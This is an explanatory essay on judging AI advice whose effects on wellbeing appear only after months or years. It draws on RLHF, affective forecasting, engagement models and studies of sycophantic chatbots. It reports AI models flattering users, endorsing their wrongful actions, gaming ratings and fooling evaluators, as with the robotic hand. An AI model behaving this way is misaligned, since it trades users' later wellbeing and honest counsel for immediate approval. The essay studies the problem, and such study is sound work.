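# Overseeing AI decisions whose effects on people's wellbeing appear only after months or years

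## What delayed effects on wellbeing are and why a judge cannot see them

AI systems give advice and make decisions that can affect a person's *wellbeing* for years. Wellbeing means how well a life is going for the person living it. A *delayed effect* is a change in someone's wellbeing that an AI decision causes but that nobody can observe at *decision time*. Decision time includes the moment when the system gives its advice or acts and the short period when a person can rate it. Much of the training of AI systems depends on ratings made at decision time, before anyone can observe delayed effects.

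Suppose a million people a year ask an AI adviser whether to leave their job. Most rate the conversation highly. Three years later they report their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average is 0.05 points lower than it would have been without the adviser. Answers differ widely from person to person, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 2 points. The average loss is tiny, but across the million people it adds up to 50,000 points, the same total as if 25,000 people had each lost 2 points.

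The adviser and its numbers are invented, but such conversations are common. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. People sought personal guidance in about 6% of them, and 26% of those conversations were about work and careers.

### From rating to reward

Developers use ratings like the client's in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people score or compare outputs. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those scores. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs get a high predicted score,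 called the *reward*. A *human judge* is anyone whose rating or approval developers use in this way, or to select or permit an AI's behaviour. The judge is often the user.

The feedback is $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where $H$ is the judge, $x$ the conversation and $\epsilon$ random noise. The reward model learns a function $\hat{r}(x)$ from many pairs of conversations and feedback, and the last step of training raises the average of $\hat{r}(x)$. None of these terms includes how the client's life is going three years later, so that can influence training only if the judge can infer it from the conversation.

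*Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target, makes the problem worse. A satisfaction score may track the quality of career advice tolerably while nobody optimises for it. When training pushes the score up, the adviser can raise it by giving better advice or by leaving clients more hopeful than the facts warrant, and the score doesn't show which happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that rewarding in-the-moment ratings has this result. In their simulated shop, ratings rose while users' real results got worse.

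### Five obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is that **the effect has not happened yet**. When the client closes the chat, she has not resigned, let alone met her next manager, so her rating is a forecast. Judging an action by its expected results before they occur is called *foresight evaluation*. A panel of career counsellors with an hour for every transcript might forecast better. It would catch reckless advice, such as telling someone with no savings to quit tomorrow, but it would not know that the new employer will fold in fourteen months. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) note that predictions of how lives turn out can be surprisingly inaccurate, whether experts or algorithms make them. To find out why, they interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study, and concluded that the sources of unpredictability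 in those families' stories may apply broadly.

A judge who is asked about long-term benefit still has to forecast it. *When AI Gives Advice (2025)* compared AI and human answers to people seeking advice online, using a "long-term benefit" framing. It cautions that this framing is no substitute for evaluating safety, and that long-term safety still needs validation over longer periods.

Casper and colleagues discuss a related failure in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because that looked like grasping from the viewer's angle. Casper and colleagues class such gaps in what the judge can see as tractable, and that seems right for the hand, since another camera could show whether it was holding the object. A delayed effect has not happened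 yet when the judge rates the decision, so the judge cannot observe it from any angle. People also don't reliably notice what they can see. The same survey cites an experiment in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries despite having unlimited time.

**Some effects build up over many small interactions.** Suppose a client returns to the adviser forty times in a year, and each reply slightly favours the view that her boss is the problem. Every transcript would pass review. By December she has stopped raising difficulties with her colleagues and wants to leave. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying (2026)* reports a longitudinal experiment, one that measures the same people at two or more times, on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. The experiment found lasting effects on the median user,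 whereas public concern had centred on rare and severe cases. A judge could read all forty transcripts, but Casper and colleagues point out that, on a finite budget, paying for long conversations means getting less or worse feedback. A judge who did read them all would still have to work out how much of the client's change of heart came from the adviser and how much from her boss.

Advice also affects **people who never took part in the conversation**, such as a partner who moves city, a child who changes school or a colleague who inherits the work. None of them rates the adviser, and the 0.05 points do not include them. The AI has only the client's description of them. This one-sidedness has measurable consequences. Anthropic's automatic classifier flagged sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall but in 25% of those about relationships, where the model often agreed that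 the absent party was in the wrong. *Tailored to you (2026)*, a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites experiments in which sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships with others. A conscientious judge can ask how the partner will fare, but has only the client's account as evidence. Recruiting partners as judges would add their side of the story, but they would still have to predict effects that appear only after months or years.

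**The effect is also too small to see in one life.** A loss of 0.05 points is 0.025 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen client is less satisfied than an otherwise similar person who never used the adviser is about 50.7%, barely above chance. Even if a counsellor had the three-year scores of a hundred former clients, their average would have a standard error of 0.2 points, four times the effect, so she could easily draw the wrong conclusion however honestly she reflected on her experience. Research trials have the same problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships (2025)*, relationship-seeking AI lifted mood for a while but had no discernible effect on emotional health over a month. The interval around that estimate extends 0.05 standard deviations either way, so an effect as small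 as the adviser's could go undetected.

The same average might instead come from 25,000 people losing two points each while everyone else is unaffected. Those losses would be large enough to notice, but nobody could trace them to the adviser, because people's satisfaction drops by two points for all sorts of reasons.

That leads to the obstacle that waiting does not cure: **nobody ever observes the counterfactual**, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the AI's decision. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gives the standard statement. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the satisfaction of person $u$ three years after using the adviser, and $Y_c(u)$ her satisfaction at that date had she not used it. The effect on her is

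$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

Only one of the two quantities ever exists, so nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It applies to the client as much as to any outside judge, because when she looks back and is glad she left, she is comparing her life with one she has imagined.

Researchers can estimate an average effect, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, using different people for each term. The most dependable way is a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who receives the treatment. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later gap between their averages is evidence of an effect if it is larger than luck would explain.

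*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) shows why randomization matters. People who could not decide something, such as whether to quit a job, tossed a coin to help them. In the working-paper version, those who made a big change, whichever way the coin landed, reported being substantially happier two and six months later. This alone is weak evidence that the change made them happier, because people who go through with a change may differ from those who don't. Levitt therefore compared people by how the coin landed instead. Those whose toss favored change were more likely to make one, and they were happier six months later.

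A trial of AI advice shows the same problem. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies if they were in the control group. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice (64.8% of those who had discussed careers). The trial found no difference in wellbeing at follow-up between the groups as assigned. People who followed the advice did show larger gains in wellbeing than those who did not, but so did control participants who followed suggestions about their hobbies. A company looking only at its own users could therefore mistake those gains for an effect of the advice. The trial ran for weeks, so it cannot settle what happens after three years.

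Without a comparison group, a developer has only the conversations to study. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Even a large trial gives an average effect, so it could show that the job adviser lowers satisfaction by 0.05 points without identifying any client it harmed.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

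Even a complete record of those three years would not settle how to judge wellbeing, because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their theories into three main groups. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person in a way that neither pleasure nor desire fully explains.

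Suppose a pharmacist, with the adviser's encouragement, takes a well-paid job running a laboratory far from her friends and family. Three years later her days are tense and often lonely, with more bad hours than good. She has wanted to run a laboratory since she was twenty, and still wants that more than anything else. She has learned a great deal and lost touch with most of her friends. A hedonist would conclude that the move made her life worse. A desire theorist who gives priority to her central ambitions would conclude that it made her life better. An objective-list theorist has to weigh the knowledge against the friendships, and two such theorists with different lists could disagree.

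Desire theorists also disagree about which desires count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a young man, raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay because he has no conception of life outside. His wish is real but uninformed, so some theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the facts. Someone deciding whether to leave the only trade she has ever practised is in a similar position.

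The life-satisfaction scale in the example doesn't exactly match any of these accounts. It records how a person rates her own life on one date, and a poor third year may be part of a life that is improving. Measures like this are indicators of wellbeing, and choosing one means taking a position on what counts as a good result, which more data cannot settle.

### Cases outside chatbots

The same obstacles arise when there is no conversation to rate. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, describe a hospital officer who must choose between two AI systems that screen retinal scans for diabetic eye disease. False alarms lead to over-treatment, while missed cases delay treatment, which makes it more expensive and less likely to work. The officer has to decide which error is worse without data on how either affects patients' lives. They also discuss software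 that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending for parole boards. If a board refuses parole, nobody learns how the prisoner would have lived outside during those years.

The problem is acute for software that recommends where to settle refugees. A placement officer can confirm on the day that a town has a free flat, but it takes years to learn whether the parents will find work and the children will make friends. Because the family can live those years in only one town, nobody can observe how they would have fared in another.

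### Possible replacements for the judge

Researchers can measure the same people over months or years and compare them with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that doesn't get the change. If that takes too long, they can estimate the later effect from *surrogates*, early measurements that help predict it. Developers can also wait to collect ratings until the results are in, which is called *hindsight evaluation*. During training, they can show judges simulated outcomes so that ratings depend less on expectations the AI has shaped. They can also use *process-based supervision*, approving or rewarding the steps the system takes to reach its decision instead of the results.

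## How immediate approval differs from later wellbeing

A client who rates career advice is partly predicting how she will feel after acting on it. Psychologists call this *affective forecasting*. *Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005) reviews experiments showing that people can usually tell whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but usually overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Wilson and Gilbert call this error the *impact bias*.

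In one experiment, college students predicted how happy they would be a year after a random draw sent them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected a large difference, but the two groups turned out to be almost equally happy. University teachers similarly overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after failing to get tenure.

People overestimate how much an event will affect them partly because they focus on it and overlook the other things that will fill their days. A client picturing a new job may think about the work and the salary but not her commute or her father's illness. When researchers asked football fans to think about what else would be on their minds after a big match, the fans predicted that the result would affect them less.

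People also fail to foresee how quickly they will come to terms with a setback. In another experiment, people turned down for a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had made the decision than if a panel had, since one interviewer is easier to dismiss. They had not expected the number of interviewers to affect how they felt.

These errors probably distort ratings of advice. A client who expects a new job to transform her life may rate an adviser who agrees with her above one who correctly warns that she will feel much the same in a year. Wilson and Gilbert also report that people are often happier with choices they cannot undo, because they work harder to make the best of them, but tend to avoid such choices. So advice to keep her old job open could please the client today but leave her less content with the new one.

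### Relief now and regret later

Even a client who forecasts well may approve of bad advice if she cares more about relief now than about harm later. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists a bias called *future anhedonia*, the belief that feelings will be less intense in the future than they are now. Someone who dreads a difficult talk with her manager feels better as soon as an adviser tells her she can skip it, and the months of tension that may follow seem mild by comparison.

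*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this kind of conflict mathematically for online media platforms. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

The model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The user sees one item at a time, such as a video or a post. While system 2 is interested, each item has an average net value to it of $\bar{v} - W$, where $W$ is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability $q$. Once system 2 loses interest, the user may still continue, because each item tempts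 system 1 to keep going with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call *moreishness*. These extra items give system 2 nothing, so it loses $W$ on each.

For a user who visits the platform, the expected length of a session, $E[T]$, and its expected net benefit, $E[S]$, are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the net benefit of using the platform would be negative, the user stays away, and session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are both zero. The platform can observe $T$ but not $S$. Sessions may get longer because the content interests the user on reflection (system 2) or because system 1's impulses keep the user from stopping, and session length alone does not show which.

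Suppose $\bar{v}=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, and the platform changes only the moreishness of its content:

| Moreishness ($p$) | Expected session length | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 6 |
| 0.91 | 15 items | about 0 |
| higher still | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (the pull to keep consuming) varies, engagement always peaks at the point where a visit becomes worthless to the user. A platform guided by session length would see steady improvement until it lost the user altogether.

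Their main result covers content that can vary in all three respects, $p$, $q$ and $\bar{v}$. If the content that maximises engagement gives users less benefit than the best content, it must either be more moreish than the best content, or hold system 2's interest for longer while giving it less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An AI adviser could have either fault. It could flatter a client so that she sends another message, or take forty messages to settle something that needed five.

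They also show when engagement is a good guide. If moreishness never exceeds a small number $\alpha$, and the average value of an item always lies within $\beta$ of some value $v_0$, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

$$2\beta\,E[T^*] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where $E[T^*]$ is the expected session length under the content that is best for her. This limit shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do. A host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad.

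The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it mistakenly infers what they want from what they do. Commercial greed therefore does not explain the result. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking with surveys, for instance by asking whether users feel worse about longer sessions. Such a survey could reveal time that users already regret spending, but it would help less with career advice, whose consequences come long after the survey.

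### What training on approval adds

Goodhart's law suggests that training on ratings will widen the gap between approval and later benefit. To see by how much, suppose a client's rating is the sum of $B$, the later benefit of a reply, and $F$, how good the reply feels beyond that benefit. Across the replies a model could give, $B$ and $F$ have standard deviations $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_F$ and a correlation of $\rho$. If both follow bell curves, choosing replies that score one point higher changes the average later benefit by

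$$\frac{\sigma_B^2+\rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_F}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_F^2+2\rho\,\sigma_B\sigma_F}.$$

Suppose a reply's rating is the sum of how good it feels, $F$, and how much it later benefits the person, $B$, and that the standard deviation of $F$ is twice that of $B$. If the two are uncorrelated, each extra point of rating predicts only 0.2 points more benefit. If replies that feel better tend to help less, with a correlation of −0.75, each extra point predicts 0.25 points less benefit. Higher ratings start to predict less benefit once the correlation falls below −0.5. How much training on approval hurts people therefore depends on how often pleasant advice is also bad advice, which researchers have to measure.

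### Single conversations about conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases.

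Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat. Afterwards, those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the other model, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again.

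An earlier preprint of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests one possible reason. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and considered that person's point of view less. Readers could easily fail to notice this and rate the advice highly.

These experiments measured judgements and intentions straight after a conversation. They do not show whether people's friendships or lives got worse afterwards. In the imagined dilemmas, the comparison group read that they were in the wrong, so the difference between the groups combines the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism.

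### Three weeks of agreement

To separate the two effects, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI as their main comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (May 2026). The neutral AI presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The researchers ran five studies with 3,075 participants and preregistered all five, recording their plans before seeing the results.

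Researchers first asked 228 people what support they wanted when they needed advice. People wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Another 391 people then discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic one higher on those kinds of support, but no higher on practical information.

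In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice about a problem, then talked the problem over with an AI. Those who got the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

The fourth study was a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters and rated each one when it ended. Compared with participants who had the neutral or challenging AI, those with the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more willing to act on the advice. A developer who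 had only these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic AI.

The same participants, those in the sycophantic group, reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people, so the change seems to lie in how they experienced that time. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how well participants felt understood. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

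Of these findings, this one comes closest to directly showing that approval and wellbeing can diverge. However, satisfaction with social contact was an exploratory measure, which the researchers listed in advance but did not make a main test of the trial. The effect was also small, at 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time. The three AI styles did not differ in their effect on participants' emotional wellbeing. Nor did the sycophantic AI make people feel less understood by others or less intellectually humble than the neutral AI did, and both were main outcomes.

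The set-up may also have exaggerated what happens in ordinary use. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to be sycophantic and chose topics where the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in such cases. But three weeks is a short time, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or level off over a year.

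A further experiment with 1,099 people complicates the explanation in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral AI, and were just as willing to take that person's perspective. Sycophantic replies may therefore leave out the other person's side without making users forget it.

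In the fifth study, 500 people talked briefly with all three kinds of AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

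### Approval in everyday use

People in experiments know that researchers are watching them, and they talk about topics the researchers have set. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. One can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will disempower her in one of these ways. An AI that confirms a user's delusion may distort her view of reality. If she lets the AI decide who is right in a quarrel, her judgement may not be her own.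 If she sends her partner a message that the AI wrote, her action may not fit her values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in some areas, reaching about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. A language model classified the conversations, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

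The approval data came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations where the potential was moderate or severe got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation did. This does not prove that users liked the disempowering part, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

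The pattern changed in conversations that contained signs of actual harm. Users who had visibly adopted a false belief still gave above-average approval. Most comparable users in the December sample kept their false belief, so they had no reason to complain. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own. Some had sent a message drafted by the AI and come back to say "it wasn't me". The method partly explains that drop, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs. Still, the contrast suggests that ratings reveal harm mainly when users have already noticed it.

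Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the December conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, which they regard as probable lower bounds. They examined each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same chat. A man who sends a harsh message at noon and loses his girlfriend by evening may return to complain. Someone who resigns in March and realises two years later that she misjudged her manager has little reason to reopen the chat, and her thumbs up from March stays in the data. Others never connect their unhappiness with the advice. A better classifier could not detect regret that is missing from the text.

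The researchers also tested whether a reward model gives disempowering replies higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. If it scored disempowering replies higher, the chosen replies should have become more disempowering as the sets grew. They became neither much more nor much less disempowering, so the reward model didn't reliably protect against disempowerment either. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may explain why its scores did not show the apparent preference for disempowering replies found in users' raw ratings.

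### Do users' choices reveal their interests?

One can read all this evidence as supporting the users' choice. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort more than analysis, and feeling understood is good in itself on most accounts of wellbeing. The people who chose the sycophantic AI had tried two alternatives and gave sensible reasons for their choice. The downside found after three weeks was a small drop in one exploratory measure. The British advice trial in the last section found no change in wellbeing at follow-up.

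People may also reasonably want to defer. Patients follow doctors' instructions and clients let lawyers write their letters, often because they would rather spend their time on other things than become experts. Sharma and colleagues accept that users' ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer, and say deference is not in itself disempowering.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues is open to a similar objection because it assumes that what is good for a person is what their forward-looking self (system 2) values. A hedonist might reply that an hour spent laughing at silly videos was an hour of pleasure, whatever the person thinks of it afterwards. Even within the model, some moreishness can make the user better off if the content that tempts system 1 is also more valuable to system 2.

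These points count against treating every flattering reply as a harm, but they give weaker support for using approval as a guide to later wellbeing. The 54.6% chose after three exchanges with each AI, before any advice could have had consequences, so they were judging the conversation rather than its results. Also, if someone approves of a reply because she now believes something false, her approval doesn't mean she agreed to be misled.

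Reasonable deference also depends on people knowing whom they are deferring to. A patient trusts a doctor partly because doctors have training and professional duties. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was more objective. Those participants seem to have mistaken agreement for an impartial judgment, which is different from knowingly asking for comfort.

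A fairer test would be to inform people of the likely downsides before they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues propose studying whether warnings about later consequences change people's preferences. If most users still picked the sycophantic AI after learning that it might make time with their friends less satisfying, it would be much harder to call their choice a mistake.

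## Measuring wellbeing over months and years

Someone has to measure the later effects of an AI adviser before anyone can warn users about them. The most direct way is to follow people over time and see how their lives go. For the invented job adviser, a research team could recruit people who are thinking of leaving their jobs, give a randomly chosen half access to the adviser, and ask everyone about their life satisfaction three years later. The team's choices at each step can change the result.

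### The parts of a longitudinal study

The team first chooses an *outcome*, the thing it will compare at the end. It should commit to one main outcome before seeing any data. If it tests twenty unrelated outcomes that the adviser doesn't affect, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% threshold.

The next step is to take a *baseline*, a measurement of everyone before the AI can have affected them. It shows whether the groups started out alike. It also makes the final comparison more precise, because much of the variation between people three years later was there at the start. A baseline is less useful if it comes late. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform of chatbots that play characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Only people who had used the platform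 for more than a month could join, and about half had used it for over a year. If their first months on it had changed their wellbeing, the baseline already included that change.

A *comparison group* provides an estimate of what would have happened without the AI. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use Flourish, an app built around an AI wellbeing coach, or to join a waiting list. Both groups answered surveys at the start and every two weeks for six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups during the term, so without the waiting list, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the app. Mindfulness fell among students on the waiting list but held steady among those with the app, a difference that a study of users alone would have missed.

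Compared with students on the waiting list, those with the app gained in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster. By week six they also reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. The app made no detectable difference to negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Because students were assigned to the app at random, these gains are evidence that offering it had an effect. However, Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may have come from feeling supported or from knowing what the researchers hoped to find. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, and the lowest p-value for whether the groups diverged over time was 0.02. A strict correction for that many tests would require a value below about 0.004. Two authors work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares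 in it, though the others led recruitment and data collection.

The measured effect also depends on the comparison group. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found that people were happier just after talking to a chatbot than just after writing a journal entry on the same topic, especially when the topic was something like guilt or depression. In the British advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues found that people felt slightly worse just after discussing a personal problem with an AI than after chatting with one about hobbies. Both results can be true, since talking to a chatbot about guilt may be more cheering than writing about it alone, and hobbies may be a more cheerful subject than problems. Neither study included a group who talked to a friend, as many of the job adviser's clients might otherwise have done.

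The team must also decide on *follow-up times*. A client who resigns may be worse off after three months of job hunting, delighted after nine months in a new job, and back to her usual self after three years. A single survey could show harm, benefit or no effect, depending on when it was done. More surveys would track these changes, but each costs money and gives people another chance to drop out.

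As Levitt did with his coin tosses, the team should compare everyone by randomly assigned group, even people who never opened the adviser. Including those people dilutes the measured effect. If only half of those offered the adviser use it, and it affects only its users, the average effect across everyone offered it is half the average effect on users.

### Choosing a measure of wellbeing

The simplest measure is a life-satisfaction question, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered on a scale from 0 to 10. It takes seconds to answer, so a team can repeat it for decades, and each person decides what matters in her life. But it reduces all of that to one number, and a person's answer may depend on whether she is comparing herself with her sister or with her own hopes at twenty.

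Mood reports record how people feel at the moment. Heffner and colleagues asked "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers can send such a question to people's phones several times a day and average the answers to estimate how pleasant their days are without relying on memory. Few people would tolerate this for three years, so a long study would probably sample a week at a time.

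These two measures can disagree. The pharmacist in the first section, who was tense and lonely in the job she had always wanted, might report low mood but high life satisfaction. A hedonist would have more reason to trust her mood reports, and a desire theorist her life-satisfaction score.

Clinical scales cover a defined recent period. The WHO-5, from the World Health Organization, measures how often in the past two weeks a person has felt, for example, cheerful or rested, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) covers symptoms of depression over the same period. Its two-question version, the PHQ-2, runs from 0 to 6, and a score of 3 or more suggests that someone may be depressed and needs a fuller assessment. Healthy people usually score near the bottom of the PHQ, so their scores can't fall much even if their lives improve. Cachia and colleagues give this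 as one reason why their app, which they tested on ordinary students, had no effect on depression.

Clinical thresholds help find harms that don't show up in an average. Luettgau and colleagues counted the participants who crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up two to three weeks later, and those whose score worsened by at least two points. In each condition, about 6–8% of people deteriorated in these ways, with similar rates whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. This is some evidence that the advice did not badly harm a minority while leaving the average unchanged. But only about one participant in nine was in the hobby group, too few to reveal a modest difference between rates this low.

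Objective outcomes include employment, earnings, hospital admissions and divorce. A team can often get them from official records, even for people who have stopped answering surveys. But the same outcome can be good for one person and bad for another, as a divorce can be a relief or a disaster. Jenkins and Nericcio propose choosing such measures with the *capabilities approach* of the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which judges a life by what the person is able to do and be. Evaluators would pick the capabilities that matter for the system, find a measure for each, and enter the results on a "Human Impact Scorecard". For software that places refugees, the scorecard might include whether the parents have work and whether the children have friends. If one system did better on work and another on friends, someone would still have to decide which mattered more.

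Researchers can also combine several measures. Luettgau and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method, to condense ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score. This averages out some of the noise in each questionnaire, but a fall in mood and a rise in satisfaction, like the pharmacist's, could cancel out.

### Adaptation and response shift

*Adaptation* is the gradual fading of a feeling after a change in someone's life. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recorded something like it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks, and chose at random how *relationship-seeking* it was, meaning how much it behaved like a friend. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale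 of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Adaptation is a real change in how people feel, but it means that a survey's result depends on when the survey is done. Suppose a bad job move lowers a client's life satisfaction by one point at first, and the loss halves every six months. After three years only about 0.016 points of the loss remain, which no survey would detect. But her total loss over those three years is equivalent to being 0.7 points less satisfied for one year. A team can estimate that total by surveying people several times.

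*Response shift* is a change in how a person uses the scale. Imagine a client who rates her life 6 in her old job, spends a year under a harsh manager, then finds a job just like the old one and rates her life 8. Her life is as good as it was before, but she now judges it by a lower standard. People may also change which parts of life they take into account, as when a new parent stops caring much about promotion.

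Suppose that a reported score is $R = W + s$, where $W$ is the person's wellbeing and $s$ is the part that depends on her standards. A randomised trial estimates

$$\Delta R = \Delta W + \Delta s,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference that the AI makes. If three years of ordinary life change everyone's standards equally, $\Delta s$ is zero and the comparison is sound. But an AI adviser may change people's standards itself. One that encourages clients to expect more from work could lower their ratings of jobs that are no worse than before, and one that tells them all jobs are dull could raise those ratings. The drop in social satisfaction in the three-week sycophancy trial could partly be a shift of this kind, as people spent just as much time with others but may have come to expect more understanding from them.

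Researchers can check for response shift by asking people at follow-up to rate their earlier life again by their current standards. This relies on memory, and a client who wants to believe she chose well may remember her old job as worse than it was. Researchers can also ask people at both dates to rate the lives of the same invented characters. If the ratings fall, standards have probably risen, provided people judge the characters as they judge themselves. Neither check shows whether a change of standards is itself good for someone. A woman who stops comparing her career with her brother's, for example, may really be better off.

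### Findings from trials lasting weeks

In a month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect of relationship-seeking AI on emotional health or on social health, a score combining loneliness and social connection. They also randomly assigned people to talk about either emotional matters or politics. Those assigned emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

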